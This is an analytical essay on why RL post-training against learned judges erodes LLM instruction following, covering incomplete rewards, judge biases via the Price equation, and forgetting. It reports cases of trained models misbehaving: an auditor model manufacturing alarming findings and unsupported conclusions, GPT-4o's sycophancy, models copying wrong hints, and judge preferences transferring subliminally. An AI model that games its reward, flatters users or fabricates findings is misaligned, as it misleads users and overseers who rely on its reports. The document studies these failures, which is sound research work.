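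According to Proposition 3.2, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break a tie. Xu slightly raises the long-run value of the preferred choice, then works backward to find a reward function that would produce the new value. The reward changes by less than twice as much as the value, so both changes can be tiny. In principle, a very small bonus for staying under 100 words would be enough. Xu illustrates this with an experiment in which Aggarwal and Welleck gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which its reasoning missed a requested length. Missing by 100 tokens lowered the reward by only 0.03, yet the model learned to control the length of its reasoning with no loss of accuracy.

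A small preference in the wrong direction would break the tie just as easily, and GRPO can magnify it. If two long answers score 6.02 and two short ones 6.00, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 gives advantages of +1 and −1. A bias too small for anyone to notice in the judge's scores could thus train the policy to ignore word limits.

Neither proposition implies that compliance will fall. When two answers get exactly the same reward and training includes a KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's odds between them, so if the short answer was four times as likely before training, it still is afterward. Proposition 3.1 compares the trained policy with the best possible one, but the starting model may also fall short of the best. Xu writes that such a policy takes "the path of least resistance", but nothing in the propositions implies that the compliant answer is harder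 to write. Xu also applies the theory to MathIF, a study in which training on mathematics reduced compliance, and explains the drop by saying that the model devotes its capacity to correctness. This explanation depends on the shared resource, which the propositions about ties do not include.

### Losses that fit and gains that do not

The best evidence for competition is that training on instruction following can lower scores on other skills, as well as the reverse. In the Rubicon experiments, training only on creative rubrics lowered IFEval scores, and training only on instruction following lowered scores on a test of emotional intelligence. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) likewise reports that training with checkers can lower Arena-Hard scores. Competition for a shared budget would produce this pattern, but so could forgetting.

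*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also contains evidence against a tight budget. A later training stage with a learned judge recovered the lost preference scores with a negligible effect on instruction following. If the two shared a budget that was already used up, the recovery should have worsened instruction following. Perhaps the policy had room to improve on both, or perhaps the judge also rewarded instruction following.

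In other runs, instruction following improved under a reward that did not target it. Zhang and colleagues found a small gain after chat training alone. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports moderate improvements on IFEval and InFoBench after reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model, mainly in smaller models and not consistently across tests. In the checklist study, however, a Skywork reward model produced the largest strict loss of any judge. *Rufus-Air* reports that instruction-following training brought larger gains when training on reasoning came first, and explains that a model has to reason about complex constraints before it can meet them.

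Defenders of the explanation can reply that effort on a measured attribute can also benefit an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang allow for this when the two are correlated, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's complements work in a similar way. The gains are therefore compatible with an incomplete reward, but incompleteness alone doesn't predict whether compliance will rise or fall. To predict that, a researcher would have to know beforehand which behaviors compete. If they compete for answer length, for instance, compliance with tight word limits should fall much more than compliance with bans on particular words.

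The FollowBench results for Skywork also fit a general budget poorly, since the largest drop came on prompts with only one constraint.

### Completing the reward

If this explanation is right, the remedy is to include instruction following in the reward with enough weight. If the reward in the example becomes ln q + w · ln c, training ends at c = w/(1 + w). With w = 1, compliance gets half the budget, which is the true optimum, but with w = 0.25 it gets only a fifth. A judge that gives compliance too little weight can therefore do nearly as much damage as one that ignores it. This may be why strict accuracy fell under the UltraFeedback score, in which instruction following counted for a quarter.

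Developers don't have to foresee every omission if they can revise the reward during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility rises if developers always reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of the shared resource, as long as the steps are small and the optimizer doesn't waste the resource. In the example, those gains are 1/q for quality and 1/c for compliance. At q = 0.2 they are 5 and 1.25, so the developer should reward quality, then switch to compliance if q goes past 0.5. In practice, this would mean testing how well the model follows constraints throughout training and adding a reward for following them when scores begin to fall.

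Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable system, specifying a safe fixed objective based on outcomes would take an impractical amount of information. But they accept that most known failures of this kind are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Developers can surely fix a model that ignores word limits this way.

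Combining the rewards is a more immediate difficulty. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a fixed weighted sum can steer training toward whichever qualities are easier to improve or more often rewarded, even when every reward in the sum is sound. Still, when Weng and colleagues trained several models on a reward that covered both explicit constraints and open-ended quality, every model's average score rose, with gains on both kinds of test.

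## Second explanation: the judge prefers answers that break instructions

Whether an incomplete reward raises or lowers instruction following may depend on which answers score highest. If the highest-scoring answers break instructions more often than other answers to the same prompt, training will make the model break instructions more often, even if the judge never checks whether answers follow them.

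Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, argue that reinforcement learning changes language models in much the same way. They use the term trait hitchhiking for when a trait that the reward doesn't target becomes more or less common because it appears in answers that score high or low.

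### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues arrive at the same equation, with the policy before and after a training step in place of the two generations.

Let s be the trait score of an answer, here 1 if the answer meets a constraint and 0 otherwise. The compliance rate T is the average of s over the policy's answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before, so ω = 2 means the step made the answer twice as likely. E is the average over the old policy's answers. Since probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, E[ω] = 1.

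Weighting each old answer by ω gives the new policy's average, so the change in compliance is

T_new − T_old = E[ω · s_new] − E[s_old]

= ( E[ω · s_old] − E[s_old] ) + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

= Cov(ω, s_old) + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

The last line uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages, together with E[ω] = 1.

The covariance, or selection term, is negative when the answers that became more likely are the ones that break the constraint. The other term, transmission, measures changes in the trait score of the same answer. For a word limit this term is zero, because a 90-word answer has 90 words whichever version of the model writes it. Transmission matters for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because training can change how the model represents a concept. It would also be nonzero if a researcher switched to a stricter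 grader between tests.

The derivation's only assumption about training is that the new policy never produces an answer that was impossible under the old one. The equation therefore holds for reinforcement learning, DPO and supervised training, and no experiment could refute it. Explaining why models trained on a judge's score lose instruction following also requires a claim about how ω depends on that score.

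### How the score changes compliance

The KL-penalized objective supplies that claim. For each prompt, the policy that maximizes it is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the KL term depends on the policy π. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. π* multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If one answer scores β points more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. DPO relies on the same formula but uses preference pairs instead of explicit scores.

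Now let β shrink, so that 1/β grows and the optimum moves away from the starting model. Each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the answer's score and the current average score. Adding up these changes over the compliant answers gives

rate of change of T with respect to 1/β = Cov(s, r)

For a constraint that an answer either meets or breaks, the covariance has a simple form:

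Cov(s, r) = T · (1 − T) · (average score of compliant answers − average score of the rest)

So compliance starts to fall if compliant answers score lower on average than the others.

Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of answer to the prompt about autumn leaves. With probability 0.6 the answer is compliant and good, and the judge gives it a 6. With probability 0.3 it is long and bulleted, which breaks the instructions, and it gets an 8. With probability 0.1 it is compliant but poor and gets a 3. The compliant answers average 5.57, so the starting covariance between compliance and score is 0.7 × 0.3 × (5.57 − 8) = −0.51.

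| Policy | Compliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 6.3 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 43% | 7.1 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 21% | 7.6 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 4% | 7.9 |

If the judge instead gives the good compliant answer an 8 and the bulleted one a 6, compliance rises to about 94% at β = 1. The starting model, the penalty and the prompt are the same in both cases.

Compliance can fall even if the judge doesn't prefer the bulleted answer. Suppose it gives the bulleted answer and the good compliant answer a 7 each, and still gives the poor answer a 3. The covariance is then −0.12, and compliance falls from 70% to about 67% because training removes the poor answers, which were all compliant. The loss stops once the poor answers are gone, so a judge that ignores the constraint does much less damage here than one that favors bullets.

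Because of the factor T · (1 − T), a model that nearly always complies loses little compliance at first. With the same gap in scores and a starting compliance of 99%, the rate would be −0.024 instead of −0.51. The loss would then speed up as violations became more common, and slow down again when few compliant answers remained. A test early in a run could therefore miss most of an eventual decline.

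As in GRPO, only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, because the optimum divides probability among answers separately for each prompt. To predict the direction of a loss, a researcher should therefore sample several answers to each prompt, score them with the judge, and compare the scores of compliant and noncompliant answers within each prompt. For DPO, the equivalent check is to count the pairs in which the preferred answer breaks a constraint that the rejected one meets, and the pairs in which the reverse is true.

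A negative covariance can come from competition for a shared resource, as in the previous explanation. If extra detail uses up a word limit, the most detailed answers will be the most likely to exceed it. But a negative covariance can also come from raters' tastes or the starting model's habits, without any shared resource.

### Experiments on traits the reward does not target

Soubki and colleagues ran three experiments, none of which used a learned judge. The simplest policy was a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and it either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was less common. The researchers could compute every term of the Price equation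 exactly, so its totals necessarily matched the measured trait level. When they instead estimated the selection term from samples, 64 per update brought the final total within about half a percentage point of the true change.

In the next experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", except in some runs that had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Depending on the run, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, they tested each model on 512 new questions, asking each question twice with two different wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong hint. For the other models, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answer.

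With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so hints that are right 50% of the time are useful, while hints at 25% are worthless. For a model that is weak at arithmetic, copying useful hints is probably an easy way to earn more reward. The reward was correct for every training answer, but training on it still produced a model that would copy a stranger's mistake. The final Price estimates, averaged over three runs per condition, came within 0.033 of the measured changes. On this scale, 0 means the hint has no influence and 1 means the model always copies it.

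In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of separate features. Before training, five of the 15 were most active in answers that tended to be correct, five in answers that tended to be wrong, and five showed almost no relation to correctness. They froze the network up to the point where they measured the features, so any change had to come from selection.

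Features associated with correct answers generally rose and those associated with wrong answers generally fell, while the controls stayed near their starting levels overall. Sampled Price estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured step-to-step changes. A correlation measured once, before training, predicted the direction of change fairly well but its size poorly. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the share of correct answers kept rising after that.

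*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) studies which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes these pressures quantitatively so that researchers can compare and test explanations they have mostly debated in words. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

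The same reasoning might apply to formatting. Adding detail and bullet points could raise the judge's score on nearly every prompt, whereas staying under 100 words helps only when the user asked for it. If so, training on varied prompts could reinforce the general habit faster than it teaches the model to follow word limits. The paper is about misaligned behavior, so extending its reasoning to word limits is speculative.

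### Length and formatting in judges' scores

The arithmetic of selection doesn't establish whether real judges have the wrong correlation, but some older evidence suggests that they often do for length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) trained policies against reward models and found that most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains over the starting model.

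Formatting has a similar effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models of the time all favored lists, bold text, links and emojis. Biasing less than 1% of a reward model's training data was enough to make the model significantly favor certain formatting. A developer could easily overlook such a small share of the data, and the policy would then have thousands of updates to exploit the bias.

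Models from the same period were bad at following length limits. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, added such limits to the prompts of two general preference tests and found that GPT-4 Turbo broke them almost half the time. They improved compliance by training with DPO on pairs whose prompts included length limits, which changed which answer in a pair counted as better. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but the remedy shows that correcting the correlation in the preference data can improve compliance without a change in training method.

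Training on the score of a judge that prefers long, bulleted answers should reduce compliance with "under 100 words" and "no bullet points", but increase compliance with "at least 400 words" and "give five bullet points". IFEval mixes both kinds of constraint, so the overall score could change little even if compliance with each kind changes a lot.

The available breakdowns don't clearly show this pattern. In the checklist study, training on the Skywork reward model's scores slightly raised compliance with FollowBench's format constraints and lowered compliance with its content constraints, so formatting bias can't fully explain the results there. However, that breakdown doesn't separate instructions to use bullet points from instructions to avoid them. Separating them would be an easy and fairly decisive test.

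### Judges' accuracy on constraints

A judge that favors long answers could still have the right correlation if it also deducted enough for violations, but many judges apparently don't. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the prompted judge in the checklist study. When it compared answers overall, it ranked them almost at random, and its agreement with the human-based ranking was only 0.048. Agreement rose to 0.181 when it checked each constraint separately, far below the human figure of 0.755. This is consistent with the checklist study, where training on this model's overall score led to a loss on IFEval and training on its checklist scores did not. However, the overall score in that study came from rating single answers, not comparing pairs.

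Several judges did worse when the instructions were in a system prompt, where a developer tells a model how to behave before the user writes anything. For these instructions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's overall rankings had a correlation of −0.062 with the human-based ones, and two other judges' correlations were also slightly negative. Negative values this small may well be noise, but a correlation near zero still means that a policy would get almost no reward for following the developer's instructions.

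These figures probably understate the problem for training. Wen and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if one met every constraint the other met and at least one more. Human annotators then removed pairs that differed a lot in style or writing quality, and pairs in which the less compliant answer was better in those respects. Compliance is therefore the main difference between the answers in the test. Training has no such filter, and an answer that ignores a word limit can be more detailed and better written than one that respects it. A judge that scores near zero on IF-RewardBench would then rank answers almost entirely by qualities other than compliance.

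Judging may also get harder during training. Judges in the study did worse on answers from stronger models, probably because those answers were better and varied less in quality. They also did worst on constraints about style and fitting a situation, which a program can't check.

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), gives a somewhat better picture. It tests judges in six categories, including precise instruction following, which uses constraints that code can check. The judge has to pick the one answer out of four that meets the constraint, so guessing would score 25%.

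| Judge | Precise instruction following |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.2 |

GPT-4.1 did far better in the categories for factual accuracy and safety. A developer who chose it for its overall score could therefore get a judge that detects false or harmful answers well but misses most broken constraints.

Skywork-Reward-V2 leads this comparison, but an 8-billion-parameter version of it scored 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, against 0.456 for GPT-5-mini. Its results on the two benchmarks may differ because the constraints do. *RewardBench 2* takes its types of constraint from IFEval, which developers know well, while IF-RewardBench has about five varied constraints per instruction, many of them judged by people. A model that scores well on familiar constraints therefore may not provide a useful reward on unfamiliar ones.

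Stronger judges that reason before they score make fewer mistakes. When Wen and colleagues switched off reasoning in GLM-4.6, an open model, its agreement on separately checked constraints fell from 0.422 to 0.284. However, policies can learn to fool these stronger judges too.

Even if score and compliance are positively correlated at the start of a run, the correlation can change once the policy finds answers that the starting model rarely wrote. Rosu and Wang (2026) describe a similar problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When they scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions that it hadn't established. A high score may have been a good sign of a real finding before training, but it became a worse one as the model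 adapted. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better.

### A deployed parallel: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) lists several changes to the training, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

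The covariance formula shows how that can happen. If the reward is a main signal plus w times a new one, its covariance with a trait is

Cov(s, r_main) + w · Cov(s, r_new)

Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.2 with the main signal and +0.5 with the ratings. The total is negative at w = 0.3 and positive at w = 0.5, so a moderate increase in the weight makes the reward encourage sycophancy instead of discouraging it. The ratings could still be a reasonable signal of what users found helpful.

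OpenAI's usual tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The case resembles a policy that wins more comparisons on Arena-Hard while nobody measures whether it follows constraints. The parallel is limited because the unwanted trait was agreement with users, not disobedience, and because OpenAI didn't publish figures that would separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

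### Effects on prompts outside training

The equation accounts for a change on the prompts where researchers measure it, but it doesn't explain why training on some prompts alters answers to others. In the arithmetic experiment, every hint in the final test was wrong, so copying the hints would have earned no reward. Training on those questions would therefore have selected against copying, but the models copied anyway because what they had learned from the training prompts carried over.

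The Price estimates still matched the result because Soubki and colleagues calculated ω from the trained model's actual probabilities on the test prompts. They state that the method accounts for changes and does not forecast them.

Most measurements of lost instruction following are in the same position, since the judge usually scores answers to one set of prompts and researchers then test the policy on another, such as IFEval or FollowBench. In the Rubicon experiments, training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered IFEval scores. If few of the training prompts had constraints that a program could check, the rubrics had few chances to favor answers that broke such constraints. They may instead have favored a general habit, such as writing at length, that breaks constraints in other prompts.

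Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to describe this kind of carryover. Let B be a behavior measured on other prompts. For a small training step, the change in B is roughly proportional to

A₁k₁ + A₂k₂ + … + Aₙkₙ

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i in the training step, and kᵢ is the amount by which making that answer more likely also raises B. Since the advantages in a GRPO group average zero, this sum is n times their covariance with k. So the judge's scores need to go with k, and the training answers don't need to show the behavior themselves.

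Kim and Choi tested an extreme case. A small model wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, and a judge built from the same base model scored them. The judge was ordinary in most respects, but a prompt or earlier training had given it a favorite animal. Each run had a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. After 80 updates, Kim and Choi used 40 separate items to test which of the two animals the trained model favored.

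Forty-six of the 48 versions of the experiment were valid. In 17 of these, the model's preference moved toward its judge's animal by more than chance would explain, with an expected false-discovery rate of 5%. Some of the 17 used only numbers, which can't spell any part of an animal's name. The effect disappeared in two versions where Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the twin judges. This is strong evidence that the judge's preference caused the effect.

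The shifts were small. Typically, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between twin runs, and in several versions the animal the model named hardly changed. Kim and Choi also used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and those dispositions did appear in the trained model's answers.

Judges from a different model family produced no detectable transfer of an animal preference, even though their scores reflected the preference and training changed the policy. Their preference raised the scores of different lists, and making those lists more likely didn't move the policy toward the animal. The effect of a judge's preference on other prompts therefore depends on the policy's weights as well as the judge. The experiments didn't test instruction following. In that setting, k would measure, for example, how much making a bulleted answer about leaves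 more likely also raises the chance that the policy breaks a word limit in an email. Kim and Choi could estimate k at the start of training, but k changes as the weights change, so a reliable forecast would need new estimates throughout the run.

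## Third explanation: training on one task makes the model forget others

In the checklist study, the largest loss of strict IFEval accuracy came from supervised distillation, which used no judge. Instruction following may therefore decline just because the model is learning something else. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network can lose an old ability while learning a new one, and they call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. If forgetting explains the lower scores, it matters little which answers the judge scores highly, and a judge whose score is unrelated to word limits could do as much damage as one that marks short answers down.

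### Shared weights

A language model has no separate weights for each task, so training on math problems changes weights that the model also uses to write emails. Take a made-up model with three weights, a, b and c. The log-odds that it keeps an email under a word limit are a + b, and the log-odds that it writes out its steps in a math problem are c − a. (The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.)

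At the start, the log-odds that the model respects the length limit in an email are 2.2, so it does so 90% of the time. Math training then raises the log-odds of writing out steps by 1. Gradient descent produces half of this increase by raising c and half by lowering a, which reduces the email log-odds to 1.7 and compliance to about 85%. This happens even though the training included no emails and the reward did not depend on length.

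The same arithmetic applies to a real model with billions of weights. Let g_new be the gradient for the new task, meaning the direction in which changing the weights improves it fastest, and let g_old be the same for an old task. A small step of size η along g_new changes performance on the old task by about

η · (g_old · g_new)

In the example, g_old is (1, 1, 0) and g_new is (−1, 0, 1), so their dot product is −1 and training on the new task worsens performance on the old one. If the dot product were positive, training on the new task would improve performance on the old one, which may be why chat training sometimes raises IFEval scores.

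Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, compared the gradients for math and chat prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The two often conflicted, and some parts of the network had much more conflict than others. When the gradients conflict within a part, their method subtracts from each one the component that opposes the other:

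g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

When the models were trained on both kinds of prompt at once, this correction raised Qwen's average chat score from 38.0 to 50.6 and its math score from 58.9 to 60.0. Llama's chat score rose from 23.4 to 32.8, but its math score fell from 34.1 to 33.5. The data and rewards stayed the same, so conflicting gradients probably caused much of the shortfall in chat.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

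Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under different training methods. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate stored answers. Both methods used the same prompts. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For math, Shenfeld and colleagues took the stored answers from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, and kept only the correct ones. They trained dozens of models with different settings and then ran six tests of older abilities, including IFEval.

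Under reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised training reached similar accuracy only with a substantial loss of old abilities, and in math even small gains came with a sharp drop in the old scores. Supervised training on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent it. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can also kept more of its skill with drawers under reinforcement learning than under supervised training.

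A model can score lower on a test because its answer format changed rather than because it lost an ability. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the starting and trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. But the main comparison combines the six old tests, so it doesn't show how much of their instruction-following ability the models kept.

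### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. The best predictor they found was KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task. The usual KL penalty has the two models in the opposite order. This version averages over the starting model's answers, so it is large when training has made those answers improbable. It predicts losses on old tasks even though it uses no data from them.

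Shenfeld and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a toy problem called ParityMNIST. The network must answer a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, while the supervised runs used labels chosen arbitrarily from the correct ones. One supervised version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

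They had about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved during training. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results for all the methods fell on one curve. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

| Quantity | R² on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π), starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀), trained model's answers | 0.93 |
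| Total variation between the two models' outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity, best of two measures | 0.55 |

The KL direction used in the penalty did nearly as well as the best one. The pattern also held for individual training steps. Steps that changed the network's digit answers more tended to point more toward forgetting clothing.

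For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

To test whether moving away from the starting model causes forgetting, which a close fit doesn't establish, they also built supervised labels that would move the network as little as possible. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the digits of the wrong parity, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and drew labels from the result. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another run, a network trained to imitate one trained by reinforcement learning forgot roughly as little as its teacher. At least in the toy problem, forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

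Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but a weaker connection with KL divergence. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on IFEval-style constraints, general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The table gives the average drop in score, in percentage points, on the tests each model was not trained for. Those tests included IFEval for the models trained on MMLU or Countdown.

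| Model and training task | Loss, supervised | Loss, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(π₀ ‖ π) and forgetting was 0.52. Its square, 0.27, is the share of the variation that a straight line would account for. That share isn't strictly comparable with 0.71, which came from fitting a curve.

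Combining the tasks may also weaken the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in the smallest Llama model with no loss on other tasks, while one supervised run on MMLU produced a divergence of only 3.0 in a small Qwen model, which lost 14 points. Even within one task, a larger divergence can come with a smaller loss. After supervised training on a larger model's MMLU answers, the smallest Llama model had a divergence of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points. After training on its own correct answers, it had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points.

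Lambert presents KL divergence on the new data as a practical way to estimate forgetting. The evidence for instruction following is weaker than the toy problem suggests. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation* directly tested the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting on IFEval, in models learning new facts.

In this 2026 paper, a larger KL divergence came with more forgetting on IFEval for one dataset, but often with less for another. Each correlation is based on only six models, which is too few to settle the question.

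One reason the prediction might fail is that it uses the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an old task's prompts limits how much performance on that task can fall. A small divergence on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless they resemble the old ones. A policy could stay close to the starting model on open-ended chat and still answer quite differently when a user sets a word limit.

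### Why the policy's own answers help

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its tendency to find the solution nearest the starting network. Suppose a network is shown a 4 and rewarded equally for answering with any even digit. If it starts by giving each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%, training raises each even digit to 20%, which is a KL(π ‖ π₀) of 0.22 from the starting network. Always answering 0 would be just as accurate but much further away, at 1.83.

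This holds for any reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones. Let P be the starting model's probability of a right answer. For any policy q that is always right,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ restricted to right answers) − log P

The second term is the same for every such q. The first term is zero only when q keeps the starting model's odds between right answers, so that policy is the nearest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the nearest perfect policy under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

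They also tested whether the advantage comes from learning on the policy's own answers or from making wrong answers less likely. A method that reinforced the policy's own correct answers and ignored its mistakes behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that used stored pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised training. This result is relevant to the DPO runs in the checklist study, which also used stored pairs, although the starting model had written the answers in those pairs itself.

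Having the starting model write the answers may not be enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers, which follow the distribution that is nearest according to the formula, and the models still forgot a great deal. They trained twice on at most five answers per prompt, so they may have overfitted to those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. When the policy wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

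Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh answers differently, in terms of the distance between the model's policy π and the ideal policy π*. Supervised training on answers from π* minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), which penalizes the model for missing any answer that π* would give. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which penalizes the model for giving answers that π* rarely would. The second objective might seem more likely to cause forgetting, because a model can score well on it while dropping some of the good answers.

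Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show when this intuition fails. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, and trained a policy until it had mostly learned the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge under the reinforcement learning objective and 0.64 under the supervised one. When it already had two curves, the supervised objective moved probability away from the old curve, and the policy lost 0.12 of the overlap. The reinforcement learning objective moved the second curve toward the new task and left the old curve largely intact. Language models can already do many things, so they probably resemble the two-curve policy more. Even a two-curve policy began to forget under reinforcement learning when the new task was far enough away.

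*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result, that the disturbance to old behavior shrinks exponentially as the two curves move apart. But the proof assumes that the ideal policy, π*, explicitly retains the old behavior. With a learned judge, π* favors whatever scores well, so it may itself no longer follow instructions.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the starting model's circuits (groups of components that carry out particular computations) than supervised training did, but was slower to teach the new task.

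### A second stage of reinforcement learning

Checking whether an ability survives a later stage of reinforcement learning is a more demanding test than checking whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on math with a correctness reward and on chat with a Skywork reward model, in both orders.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Math | Chat |
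|---|---|---|
| Math only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |

Training on math after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, while training on chat after math lowered the math score by only 1.3. A longer second stage lowered the first task's score more. After twice the usual chat training, the usual amount of math training lowered the chat score from 50.7 to 47.2, and twice that amount lowered it to 40.3.

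Llama-3.1-8B lost far more. Its average score on three chat tests fell from 29.2 after chat training to −0.1 after subsequent math training. Most of the drop came from WildBench, whose scale runs from −100 to 100, so the average exaggerates the loss somewhat. Scores on the other two tests also fell.

Qwen's lowest chat score in the two-stage runs, 38.3, came from a run that trained on chat last, so it isn't evidence of forgetting. Cai and colleagues found that math training made the model's answers less varied, which gave the chat stage less variety to learn from. A low score after several stages can therefore mean that the model learned less rather than that it forgot something.

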